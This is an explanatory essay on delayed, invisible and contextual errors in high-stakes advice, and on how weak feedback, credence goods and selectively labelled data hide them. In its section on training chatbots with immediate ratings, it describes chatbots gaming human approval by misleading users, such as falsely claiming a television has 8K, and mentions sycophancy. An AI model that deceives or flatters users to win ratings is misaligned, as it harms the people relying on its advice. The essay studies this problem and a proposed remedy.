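# Delayed, contextual and hidden errors in high-stakes work, and why they resist checking

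## How people find out that advice was wrong

People in medicine, law, education, government and management routinely act on answers that they cannot check when they receive them. A caseworker's refusal of a benefit or a lawyer's advice to settle may look reasonable on the day and still be an error, meaning an output or decision that was wrong for the case, given the facts and rules at the time. Whether anyone finds out depends on the outcome (what happens to the person or organisation afterwards) and on feedback (information about the outcome that gets back to whoever gave the answer). Depending on the kind of work, feedback may arrive within seconds, take years or never come. Human experts and institutions have long had this problem, and it applies equally to the AI systems that people now consult in the same fields.

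A programmer asks an AI chatbot for a function that sorts invoices by date. She runs a test, which fails in two seconds, and pastes the error message back into the chat. The test supplies a ground truth, a correct answer against which anyone can score the output. Another user, who has taken a blood-pressure tablet for years and feels well, asks whether he can stop. The chatbot says he can, which is wrong in his case. He stops and still feels well, because high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. If he has a stroke a year later, he may not remember the conversation, his doctor will not know about it, and the chatbot's developer will hear nothing. If he had rated the answer that afternoon, the rating would have recorded his satisfaction, which is only a proxy, something measured early in place of the outcome that matters.

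### The correction chain

Once people have acted on an error, five things have to happen for its source to improve. The error does harm, someone sees the harm, someone traces it to the output that caused it, and someone reports it to a person who can act. Finally, the source changes, as when a doctor drops a habit or a developer retrains a model.

Sociologists of law have a similar scheme for injuries and lawsuits. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat start with injuries that the injured person has not perceived, and ask how a few of them become perceived injuries ("naming"), then grievances ("blaming"), then disputes ("claiming"). They call each stage "subjective, unstable, reactive, complicated, and incomplete", which also applies to finding out that advice was wrong. A patient may put a bad result down to luck for years, then blame the doctor after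 talking to a friend.

Each step has a probability, given that the earlier steps have happened. The chance that a harmful error leads to a correction is the product:

P(correction | harm) = P(seen | harm) × P(traced | seen) × P(reported | traced) × P(source changes | reported)

The steps do not have to be independent for the multiplication to work, because each factor is a rate among only the errors that passed the earlier steps. In an invented example, people see the harm from 60% of harmful errors, trace half of the harm they see, and report 30% of what they trace, and the source changes after 20% of reports. The product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018, so out of 1,000 harmful errors, people see 600, trace 300 and report 90, and 18 lead to a correction.

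Doubling any one of the four factors doubles the result, but some factors can rise further than others. The 18 would rise to 30 if people saw every harm, and to 90 if the source changed after every report. An organisation will gain little by spending money on noticing problems if its real weakness is that nobody acts on reports. The example also leaves out errors that happened to do no harm, such as a wrong dose that one patient tolerated but the next may not.

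US hospitals offer a measured version. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) started from a national sample of patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, whom hospitals had discharged in October 2008. Physician reviewers identified cases in which care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals which of these events their own incident reporting systems contained. The answer, in HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), was 40 out of 293. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40, and 5 of the 40 led to changes in policy. Five out of 293 is 1.7%. (That it sits so close to the invented 1.8% is a coincidence.)

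The 1.7% is not quite a correction rate for errors, because some of the 293 events called for no correction. HHS OIG notes that care can harm a patient without anyone making a mistake. The hospitals may also have failed to find or hand over some reports, since they received the request two years after the events.

Hospital staff reported every fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, which cause harm such as infections. Even among the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death, staff reported only 2. A fall happens at one moment and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas an infection develops over days and looks like the ordinary course of an illness. Hospital administrators judged that for 62% of all the events, staff had probably not thought there was anything to report.

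HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Its 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals still missed about half. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events and missed 49%, and the status of the rest was unclear. HHS OIG had enough information to follow up on 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these and made improvements after 11. Some of the large apparent gain since 2008 may be real, but the two capture rates are not quite comparable, because the later study also counted events that hospitals picked up through other surveillance, chiefly reviews of medical records.

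### Where the chain breaks

It helps to sort errors by the step at which the chain fails, because the remedies differ.

A *delayed* error is missed at the first step because the harm has not happened yet when anyone might think to check, as with the advice about the blood-pressure tablet. The lag, the time between an output and the first sign of whether it was right, also weakens the later steps, since memories fade and people change doctors. In the 2012 study, 5% of the harm events went unreported because symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home. Administrators told HHS OIG that their systems were unlikely to catch such events unless the patient came back and staff connected the new problem with the earlier stay.

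An *invisible* error does harm that nobody sees, often because the harm is that something did not happen. For example, an adviser wrongly tells a widow that she does not qualify for an allowance. She believes him and never applies, and no record shows the money she did not receive.

With a *contextual* error people do see the harm, but they fail to trace it to the answer, because the answer is right for most people and wrong for this one. A chatbot suggests an ordinary dose of ibuprofen to a man with kidney disease. His kidneys get worse and everyone blames the disease, since there was nothing odd about the dose. (Often this is an error of omission, in which something needed is absent from the output.)

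A *social* error gets as far as the fourth step. Someone knows what went wrong and where it came from, but keeps quiet because speaking up is awkward or risky. For example, a manager uses a chatbot's script to criticise an employee in front of the team. The team sees the damage and can guess that a chatbot wrote the script, but nobody tells the manager.

One error can fall under several of these headings. The error in the tablet advice is delayed, and it is also contextual if stopping the tablets would have been safe for most people who ask. The labels still help in choosing a remedy. For example, a better reporting form might help with social errors, but it won't help with delayed ones while there is no harm to report.

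People can also remain confident in their judgments after feedback shows that those judgments are unreliable. In the 1950s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He recalls in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that statistics from the officer school indicated the assessments had negligible predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate after learning this.

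### Kind and wicked learning environments

Over a career, the same breaks in the chain affect whether a person's judgement improves at all. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms *kind* and *wicked* learning environments in 2001, and *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made them more exact. In a kind environment, like that of the programmer with her test, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links outcomes to the judgements that led to them. In a wicked environment, feedback is poor, missing or misleading. It is missing for anyone who advises people on stopping their tablets and never hears from them again, and it was misleading for a doctor whose examinations spread the typhoid that he was predicting.

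In the 2015 version, Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting where a person gathers experience with the setting where the person applies it. If the two match, apart from random noise, the environment is kind. Their example is a personnel manager who trusts a selection test because past recruits with high scores did well. His experience may mislead him in several ways. He has never seen how people with low scores would have performed, because he did not hire them. The pool of applicants may have changed without his noticing. Or the recruits with high scores may have succeeded partly because they had the best mentors.

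These mismatches are systematic, and more experience of the same kind may not remove them. After twenty years in the job, the manager can hold the same mistaken belief much more confidently. Learning environments vary in how kind they are, however, and a kind environment is not always predictable. Hogarth and colleagues note that people can make worse predictions in a kind but very noisy environment than in some wicked ones.

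Kahneman and Klein reached a related conclusion. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They argue that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn them, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

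Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive. Long-range political forecasting does not meet the first condition. The experts in Philip Tetlock's long study did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible.

Most delayed and hidden errors belong to a third situation, in which there is a regularity but no feedback. Blood-pressure treatment affects the risk of stroke in a regular way, and a large trial can measure the effect. A single doctor sees too few strokes, too late, to learn it from her own patients. Her advice can still be right, because the two conditions apply only to intuition and she can follow trial results, which are based on outcomes that other people collected. However, she can't tell from her own practice if she has misapplied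 those results.

The same person can get good feedback on some tasks and poor feedback on others, and so become skilled at only some of them. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. An auditor, for example, may be skilled with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success with short-term judgements makes them more confident in their long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise against treating confidence as evidence of accuracy, and suggest looking instead at the environment and at the expert's history of learning in it.

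Replacing the expert with a statistical formula solves part of the problem. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas beat human judges in 63, roughly tied in 65 and did worse in 8. Formulas have an advantage where the cues are weak, because they use the same cues in the same way every time. But Klein's school rightly insists that a formula needs a reliable, measurable outcome to predict, and conditions that are unlikely to change and make it obsolete. People can't fit or check a formula unless someone collects data on those outcomes.

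### Credence goods

Like the adviser, the person who receives the advice may be unable to tell that it was wrong. Economists call something a credence good when the buyer often cannot judge its quality even after buying and using it. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter contrast credence goods with search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge only after consuming them.

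Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define credence goods as those where an expert knows more than the consumer about the quality the consumer needs. When a mechanic replaces a part, the customer can see that the car runs, but not whether it would have run just as well with the old part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a partial check, which is that the customer may be able to inspect the part the mechanic took out. Someone who has received a paragraph of legal or medical advice seldom has anything similar to inspect.

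The economic theory is largely about sellers who exploit the gap by providing too much or too little. The gap also hides honest mistakes, in one respect better than it hides dishonesty. A dishonest mechanic knows the repair was unnecessary, so an investigator could in principle get the truth out of him. If the mechanic sincerely misdiagnosed the fault, nobody in the transaction knows, and the same is true of the tablet advice. The gap also weakens market discipline, because buyers cannot reward accuracy they cannot observe. A drinker can change wine merchants after a bad bottle, but the man who stopped his tablets feels fine and may well go back to the same chatbot with his next question.

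### Few reports, or few errors?

Counts of reported errors are therefore hard to interpret. The number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share that people detect and report. An office with 10 reports in a year may have made 20 errors and reported half of them, or made 500 and reported 2%. Ten of the 34 administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed said data from their own systems were sometimes difficult to interpret. For example, a rise in reports of an event could mean that it was happening more often or that staff had become better at reporting it.

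Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected fewer errors in units with better leadership and working relationships, but the detected error rate was higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. Her explanation is that the detected rate reflects both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. Eight units is a small sample, and the correlation alone does not prove her explanation. Still, the result makes ranking hospital units by reported errors look like a bad idea, since the lowest-ranked units may be the ones where staff speak up.

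Telling the two apart requires a second count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, which the physician reviewers provided for HHS OIG. The hospitals in the 2012 study would have learned of only 40 of the 293 harm events from their incident reporting systems alone.

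## Errors that appear months or years later

Imagine an advice service that gives 2,000 answers a week, of which 1% are wrong, and suppose that 26 weeks pass before anyone can tell whether an answer was right. By the time the first outcome is due, the service has made this many errors:

errors before the first outcome = outputs per week × error rate × lag in weeks = 2,000 × 0.01 × 26 = 520

With a lag of one day, the service would have made about three errors. The formula multiplies the error rate by the lag, so halving either would halve the 520. Shortening the lag is sometimes cheaper. If the service phoned a sample of clients after four weeks, the figure would fall to 80, provided the harm had left some sign by then.

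Harm continues after the source of an error is corrected. On the day the service fixes its method, 520 clients already have wrong answers whose effects have not yet appeared, and bad outcomes continue at 20 a week for another six months. A manager who watches only the outcomes might conclude that the correction had failed and undo it.

The 520 is also a minimum, because one week of outcomes is seldom enough to show that something is wrong. Suppose 5% of clients with correct answers do badly through bad luck, and everyone with a wrong answer does badly. The first week's 2,000 clients then produce about 119 bad outcomes, compared with 100 for a service without errors. Chance alone typically moves the weekly count up or down by about 10, so the extra 19 could be bad luck. After four weeks the totals are 476 and 400, chance typically accounts for about 20, and the difference is hard to attribute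 to luck. Another 60 errors occur during those three extra weeks, and the manager could make the comparison only if she already knew the 5% figure.

### When the source has gone

By the time outcomes arrive, the source of the error may no longer be in use. OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users on 23 April 2026, the date of its *Introducing GPT-5.5*. It retired the model from ChatGPT just under 25 weeks later, on 14 October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's notices. With a lag of 26 weeks, the results of answers given on launch day would have started to come in on 22 October, eight days after the model left ChatGPT.

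Developers can still use GPT-5.5 through the API, which connects it to other companies' software, as Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* explained before the retirement. An investigator could therefore ask it the same question again, but she would need the original conversation. She also might not be testing quite the same model, because OpenAI updated one version, GPT-5.5 Instant, in both ChatGPT and the API on 28 May.

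The handover can also confuse the user. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to Releasebot. Someone who went back to an old conversation to question a bad answer would have got a reply from a different model. The newer model may well be better, but nobody can tell from the switch alone whether it has the same fault.

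Human sources also disappear as advisers retire and firms close. The legal deadline for suing may pass before the client knows anything is wrong.

### How long the lag can be

In some fields, errors take much longer than half a year to surface. People exonerated by US courts in recent years had spent, on average, roughly ten to fifteen years in prison before being cleared. Endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, commonly goes undiagnosed for several years after symptoms begin. Some patients are first diagnosed with another condition, such as irritable bowel syndrome, and treated for that.

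Averages like these leave out errors that nobody has found. The average time to exoneration excludes wrongly convicted prisoners who die before anyone clears them, and the average time to diagnosis excludes patients who never get the right diagnosis. Recent errors also look rarer, and quicker to surface, than they will eventually turn out to be, because those that take longer to surface have not been counted yet. For example, a count made in 2026 can include only the wrongful convictions from 2020 that came to light within about six years.

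### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

The effects of teaching are also delayed, because a course is supposed to prepare students for later work. Most universities cannot measure that preparation well, because students choose their professors, those who had a bad first course may avoid the subject afterwards, and grading differs between professors. These problems are minor at the US Air Force Academy, which is why Carrell and West studied it in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010).

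The data cover 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The academy randomly assigned students to sections of about 20 in its compulsory courses. Everyone teaching a course used the same syllabus and gave the same exam at the same time. In mathematics, each professor marked one question for all the students, so a lenient marker could not favour his own section. Students had to take the follow-on courses even if they disliked calculus, and humanities majors were also required to take Calculus II and six engineering courses.

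Carrell and West checked whether the assignment was random. They compared the real sections with thousands of simulated ones. One of their tests rejected randomness in 3 of 80 cases and another in 1 of 80, when chance alone would produce about 4. They also checked whether later professors appeared to affect the grades students had already received in introductory calculus, which would be impossible, and found practically no effect.

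They then estimated two effects for each introductory calculus professor, adjusting for students' test scores and other background. The first, *a*, is how much the professor raised or lowered grades in the calculus course. The second, *b*, is how much the professor raised or lowered those same students' grades in the later compulsory courses. Both effects were real but small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised student achievement by about 5% of a standard deviation in either case, or about 0.6% of the final points in the calculus course.

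If good teaching simply carried forward, the professors with a high *a* would also have a high *b*. Carrell and West split the later effect into a part that carries over and a part that the first course's exam did not pick up:

*b* = ρ*a* + φ

Here ρ is the share of the calculus gain that survives into later courses, and φ is everything else the professor contributed, such as an understanding of concepts that the exam did not test. The value of ρ would be 1 if the whole gain lasted and 0 if none did. The estimate of ρ is the covariance of the two effects divided by the variance of *a*, or −0.0004 / 0.0028 = −0.14. On this estimate, students of the professors who raised calculus grades most did slightly worse than others in later courses.

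The negative covariance was not statistically significant, so its sign is much less certain than it looks. Carrell and West had written in an earlier working paper that such students did "significantly worse" later on. The 2010 draft also reports a correlation of −0.68 between professors' ranks on the two measures, but the variances and covariance in the same paper imply a correlation between the underlying effects of only about −0.15. The −0.68 comes from ranking estimates for individual professors, and it would be unwise to treat it as the strength of the real relationship.

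A safer reading is that a professor's success with current grades did not predict lasting success. Even this goes further than the school studies that Carrell and West cite. In one, about 20% of a teacher's effect survived into the following year. In another, about half of the effect in mathematics survived for one year and none for two.

The same pattern holds for rank and experience. Associate and full professors scored 0.69 standard deviations lower than lecturers on the measure of current grades and 0.70 higher on the measure of later grades. Less experienced professors may have kept closer to the tested material while others taught more broadly. All of them had an advance copy of the exam, so they could have taught to it. Carrell and West say they can only speculate about the mechanism.

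Student evaluations made the problem worse. On all six questions that Carrell and West report, students of higher-rated professors did better in the current course but worse in later ones, although three of the six negative relationships were only weakly significant. One calculus professor ranked sixth in student evaluations and seventh for current grades, but last for his effect on later courses. A department that based promotions on either early measure would have judged him favourably.

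The academy is unusual in having small classes and able students under military discipline, and grades in later courses are only a proxy for what students will know in their jobs. But a university that has only first-course grades and evaluations cannot tell whether it has the same problem.

### Practising with GPT-4

An AI tutor can create a similar gap between practice and learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, measured this gap directly in a trial that gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. The trial ran at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions in about 50 classrooms from the ninth to the eleventh grade, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high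 school math learning*.

One group of students practised without AI. Another used GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions intended to protect learning. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* describes GPT Tutor as offering hints without giving away the answer. All the students then took a test without AI.

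| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Later test without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative. If students without AI had averaged 60 marks on the test, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" while practising and then did worse on their own. A teacher who looked only at the practice grades would have thought GPT Base was helpful and GPT Tutor was very successful, but GPT Base did harm and GPT Tutor left students about where they would have been without it. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, reports that students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

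The trial found the harm because it included a test without AI and a group that never had AI. Without that group, poor test results could have been blamed on a hard topic. But the lag was short, and four sessions are too few to show whether the 17% gap would close once students noticed they were struggling, or widen over several years of schooling.

GPT-4 is also an old model by now. A newer one would probably do less harm through mathematical mistakes, but students could copy its correct answers just as easily. The result for GPT Tutor is the main reason to think that the harm depends on how the tool behaves and on what students do with it. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, reviewed other studies in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) and similarly warns that general-purpose chatbots can damage critical thinking when students use them without support that keeps them doing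 the work themselves.

More recent evidence suggests the same thing but is not a replication. FutureEd reports on *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and places it among a growing number of studies in which students appear to use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. FutureEd also says the paper does not settle whether AI is harming learning overall, or by how much.

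### Training a chatbot on immediate ratings

Developers of AI systems can make the same mistake as a university that promotes people on student evaluations, and they can make it on a much larger scale. A common way to train chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

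P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

If raters judge an answer as soon as they have read it, they have to guess what will happen when someone acts on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the answer itself influences this guess. A chatbot can earn a better rating by giving advice that leads to a better outcome, or by making the rater expect one. Training rewards both, and the cheaper route may be to raise expectations. (The best-known product of training on people's approval is sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters its users or agrees with them.)

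Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a suitable set is worth 0.8 to her, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. None of the sets in the shop has 8K, but a chatbot falsely tells her that one does, and she becomes 90% sure of it. Her expected value from buying it is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62, so she rates the false answer above an honest one, which would have led her to buy nothing. When the television arrives and she finds that it lacks 8K, the false answer is worth −1 and the honest one still 0, so her ranking reverses.

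Liang and colleagues therefore propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The chatbot gives its advice and the user makes a decision. Another model simulates what happens next, and the rater judges the advice only after seeing the simulated outcome. The rating now averages over the simulator's predictions instead of the user's beliefs after reading the answer, and the developer can keep the simulator from seeing the conversation.

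A developer that waits for real outcomes may not see them until after it has retired the model. If outcomes took half a year to appear, OpenAI would have had none from GPT-5.5's use in ChatGPT before retiring it there. Letting people come to harm in order to collect better ratings would also be unethical.

### What happened in the simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated settings, in which a chatbot advised on shopping, restaurants or online courses. In the shopping setting, each customer chose one of three products or bought nothing. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings, so no people took part in the training.

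They measured how well the customer really did, which they call true utility. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price that would have met the customer's requirement, divided by the price she paid. Paying $1,600 when the cheapest suitable set cost $1,000 would score 0.625.

During training on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose while true utility fell. The trained Llama-2-7B chatbot had an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a true utility of −0.71. Since −1 is the only negative score a customer can get, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable, and on average customers would have done better to leave the shop. Training on hindsight ratings instead produced a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18.

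These figures come from a training method called PPO, in which the chatbot keeps producing new answers and learning from their scores. With DPO, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons, immediate ratings did less damage and true utility ended at −0.51. This fits the argument, because a chatbot that can keep trying new answers has more chances to find ones that please without helping.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use finished Llama-3-8B chatbots in the simulated shop. Participants could ask about a product's features or price, received answers the chatbot had generated beforehand, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

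| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, so a company that compared them by customer satisfaction at the end of the chat would have seen no reason to prefer either, even though one produced nearly three times as much regret. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a customer's first rating and how well the customer did.

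The problems also appeared outside shopping. On one test of whether a model can recognise invented answers to questions, the original Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time. It was right 50% of the time after training on immediate ratings in the shop, and 58% after training on hindsight ratings.

### If the simulated outcome is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can remove the incentive to mislead. Even if a chatbot's exaggerations convince a customer, they can't change the result of a simulation that ignores its claims. To see how much accuracy matters, they replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training. True utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

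This is good evidence that a somewhat worse simulator is good enough for shopping, where the outcome depends mostly on whether a product has a feature listed in a table. The effects of medical advice are much harder to simulate. Suppose a simulator wrongly treats stopping blood-pressure tablets as harmless. A rater who sees the simulated patient doing well will approve of advice to stop, and training will reward that advice. The chatbot learns the simulator's mistake even though it has no incentive to deceive anyone here. If both models learned from similar text, they may well have started with the same mistake, and the simulation will then seem to confirm it.

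The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings get closer to the ideal as the rater sees more of the future. What the rater does not see can distort a comparison between two courses of events by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where N is the number of future steps on view and γ, a number below 1, sets how much less each later step counts. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range over one unit, the possible distortion is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. In the tablet example, a simulation that stops after six months shows a patient who feels well, and the stroke at twelve months never reaches the rater. Adding steps helps only if the simulator knows about the stroke. The proof also relies on discounting, which makes distant harm count for less, and a patient may not agree that a stroke in ten years matters less than one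 tomorrow.

Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when causes act through many stages over a long time, and they suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold. Someone would still have to compare those simulations with what happened to real people who took similar advice.

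## Outcomes recorded only for some cases

Comparing advice with real outcomes works only if someone can see the outcomes, and the decision itself often determines which ones are visible. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. A bank does not find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan, or an employer how a rejected candidate would have performed. If a doctor sends a patient home without a test, any disease the patient has goes unrecorded. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the data contain an outcome (the "label") only for cases that an earlier decision let through or sent for testing.

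Each of these decisions can go wrong in two ways, only one of which leaves evidence. If the judge releases a man who then commits a robbery, there is a police report, but if she detains a man who would have gone home and turned up for his trial, his file looks like the file of someone she was right to detain. A judge who learns only from the mistakes she can see will tend to become stricter. The personnel manager who had never seen how people with low test scores perform was in a similar position.

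Retraining a model on the same kind of record may make things worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) includes a small mathematical example in which a model accepts only one type of case, and every case it accepts turns out well. Retraining on those successes pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, because the cases it refuses supply no data.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between outcomes that already exist but are hidden and outcomes that come to exist only after acceptance. An untested patient either has heart disease or does not, and a later heart attack may reveal it. An undiscovered break-in on a company's network is also a hidden outcome. But if a bank never makes a loan, no repayment outcome exists, so a later investigation cannot find one.

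### What the measured error rate leaves out

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set the problem out in symbols. Let Y be the outcome, and let D be 1 if the decision-maker accepts or tests the case and 0 if not. The researcher sees Y only when D = 1, so the error rate she can measure is P(wrong | D = 1). The one she wants is

P(wrong) = P(wrong | D = 1) × P(D = 1) + P(wrong | D = 0) × P(D = 0)

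She cannot learn anything about P(wrong | D = 0) from her records. More records of the same kind would only make her estimate of P(wrong | D = 1) more precise.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients and tests 200 of them for a disease. A model flags the patients with a high predicted risk of having it.

| | Tested | Untested | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
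| Ill | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 55 | 8 | 63 |
| Healthy but flagged | 15 | 42 | 57 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags. The hospital can calculate it only for the patients it tested, where it is 55 out of 60, or 92%. The true figure is 63 out of 100, because the model misses 32 of the 40 ill patients who weren't tested. Doctors tested the people who looked ill, and those were also the easier cases for the model.

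### Verification bias

Medical statisticians call this verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when only patients with a positive result get the definitive test, studies overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. Both effects appear in the invented hospital, where the measured specificity is 89% and the true figure is 94%. The bias used to be common, and *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

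Begg and Greenes take the rate of disease among tested patients with a given result and apply it to everyone with that result. In the example, the hospital tested 70 flagged patients, of whom 55 were ill, and 130 unflagged patients, of whom 5 were ill. Applying those rates to all 120 flagged and all 880 unflagged patients gives about 94 and 34 cases, and a sensitivity of 74%. This is closer to the truth but still too high. The method relies on the assumption that, among patients with the same result, doctors are no more likely to test those who are ill. But 79% of the flagged patients they tested were ill, compared with 16% of the flagged patients they didn't test.

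The estimate for all 880 unflagged patients also rests on five ill people. If there had by chance been two instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, concludes that the corrections fail when there are few such false negatives. Its typical case is the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men above a threshold and so learn little about the men below it.

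### Heart attacks that the ECG does not show

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies models that use ECGs to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms of the syndrome, including many heart attacks, produce a characteristic ECG, but others, such as unstable angina, may leave it looking normal. Doctors have to thread a tube into the arteries (catheterisation) to see the arteries themselves, and they do this only for patients they are worried about.

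A patient with a normal ECG will usually undergo catheterisation only if something else looks wrong, such as his symptoms or a blood test. Among catheterised patients, then, a normal ECG can go together with disease, and a model that sees only ECGs may learn that a normal one is a bad sign. Schubert and colleagues express this in terms of odds. For patients with the same ECG, let *a* be the chance of testing if they have a disease that the ECG cannot show, and *b* the chance if they do not. Then

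odds of invisible disease among the tested = odds among everyone × *a* / *b*

In their simulation, *a* is 0.815 and *b* is 0.135 for the most normal ECG, so the odds among tested patients are six times as high as among everyone. For the most abnormal ECG both are 0.9, and the odds do not change. If 70% of all cases are invisible on the ECG, the simulation's settings imply these risks of disease:

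| | Tested patients | Untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Most normal ECG | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal ECG | 56% | 56% |

A model that learned the first column perfectly would tend to rank true cases below false ones among untested patients. Its AUC for these patients was 0.38, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random false one, and 0.5 is guessing. The reversal occurred only when the simulated hospital tested selectively, rather than at random, and there were invisible cases.

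Schubert and colleagues then studied real patients. At the emergency department of an urban academic hospital, 2,437 visits led to catheterisation within ten days, and 65,854 led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They trained three models on the catheterised group to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. They trained other models on 14,367 ECGs from patients at a hospital in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone angiography, an X-ray of the arteries taken during catheterisation. For untested patients, they used major adverse cardiovascular events within 30 days as a proxy for missed disease.

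| What the model learned to predict | AUC for stent or bypass, catheterised patients | AUC for 30-day events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (three models) | 0.740 to 0.770 | 0.381 to 0.478 |
| Acute blockage of an artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

A hospital that checked the first three models only on catheterised patients would have been satisfied with their performance, and would then have used them on untested patients, whom they ranked worse than chance. With the unstable-angina model, 34.3% of the untested patients in the lowest-scoring tenth had an event, compared with 5.7% in the highest-scoring tenth.

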